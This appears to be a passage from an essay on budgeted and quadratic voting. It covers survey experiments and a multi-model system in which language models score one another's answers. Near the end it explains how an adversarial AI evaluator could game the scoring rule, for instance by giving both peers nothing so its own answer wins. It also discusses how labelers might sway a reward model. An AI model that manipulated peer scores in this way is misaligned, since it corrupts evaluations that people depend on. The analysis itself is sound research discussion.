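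Most people who answered on the Likert scale chose the strongest support for gun control, including many who donated little. With credits, people who donated less tended to cast fewer votes. Moving from one end of the scale to the other predicted a significantly larger change in donations with credits than with the Likert scale. For the four later measures of behavior, the predicted change was at least twice as large with credits as with the Likert scale. Adding the importance question to the Likert scale increased the predicted change by at most 50%.

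That comparison makes the credits look somewhat better than they are, because few people cast close to the maximum number of votes, so the ends of the scale represent rarer and more committed respondents. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that noise rose along with the signal. In the later tests, they also couldn't rule out that the importance question worked as well as the credits. About 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic version, compared with 1% for the others.

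Two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, also favored credits. In *I can show what I really like* (2021), quadratic votes matched people's later behavior significantly better than Likert answers did, if people had enough credits. According to Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022), the researchers asked participants how they would donate a possible $35 prize, for instance among charities matching the survey's causes. This test may favor budgets, because dividing a prize is itself a budgeting task.

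In preliminary results from a third experiment, however, neither credits with a linear cost nor quadratic costs without a budget matched behavior significantly better than the Likert scale did. The linear result fits the theory that a linear budget leads people to neglect all but their main concerns, although a real difference may have gone undetected.

These surveys decided nothing, so respondents had no result to sway. They may still have overstated their views out of party loyalty, which a Likert scale doesn't limit, and Cavaillé and colleagues designed their comparison partly with this in mind. The surveys are good evidence that a budget reduces casual overstatement, but they don't test the trades, extra accounts and guesses about close contests that a strategic labeler could use.

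In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) studied how two voting systems affect outcomes by asking two samples of Californians about four initiatives being prepared for the 2016 ballot. One sample used a simplified quadratic scheme. The other used storable votes, with one regular vote on each initiative and a bonus vote to add to any of them. Both systems let minorities win some of the time and produced higher total welfare than majority voting.

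A bonus vote is much easier to explain than a quadratic cost. In the running example, if B's two supporters use their bonus votes on B and A's three supporters use theirs elsewhere, B wins four votes to three. *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mental effort of quadratic surveys has held back their use, and proposes an interface in which people organize the options before they vote.

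### AI models that score one another

The arithmetic of budgeted scoring isn't a burden for AI evaluators. In *Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026), three language models answer the same problem, score one another's answers, and try again after seeing the scores and criticism. The models don't see who wrote which answer and can't vote for their own. Each has 100 points to distribute, and the system scales the scores down if a model exceeds this total.

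The system then divides each score by 100 and takes the square root, which amounts to a quadratic cost. If a model gives its two peers 80 and 20 points, they receive 0.89 and 0.45, so a ratio of four to one becomes two to one. The answer with the highest average wins the round.

On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, a group of smaller models scored 82.5% in its best round with the quadratic budget and 78.3% without it. The gap is a little more than one problem per attempt. The test doesn't separate the effect of the budget from that of the square root.

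Pecerskis and Smirnovs also use the budgeted scores to decide when to stop. An evaluator who gives all the points to one answer contributes a total of 1 after square roots are taken, while one who splits them evenly between two answers contributes 1.41. They treat a total near the maximum as a sign that the models have converged. Stopping at that point gave 80.0% accuracy after an average of 3.8 rounds, while the best result took six rounds.

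These models were trying to solve the problem, and the scoring rule offers little protection against a model that scores its peers to make a particular answer win. An evaluator favoring one peer over the other does best by giving them 100 and 0, because votes can't be negative and the budget covers only one problem. An evaluator favoring its own answer does best by giving both peers nothing. It can do this without penalty because the system scales down totals above 100 but doesn't raise lower ones. Pecerskis and Smirnovs leave the effect of adversarial models to later work.

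Whitfill and Slocum suggest a fixed budget for stated payments as a topic for future research on reward models. None of the experiments in this section trained a reward model on budgeted labels, and none involved labelers who wanted to influence one. A developer who tried it would have to choose the batch size carefully, because larger batches let labelers express stronger priorities but also let a determined labeler have more influence on a single comparison. With 100 credits for 25 comparisons, a labeler can cast 2 votes on each or 10 on one, which gives that comparison five times the weight. With the same 100 credits for 100 comparisons, a labeler can cast 1 vote on each or 10 on one, which gives it ten times the weight.
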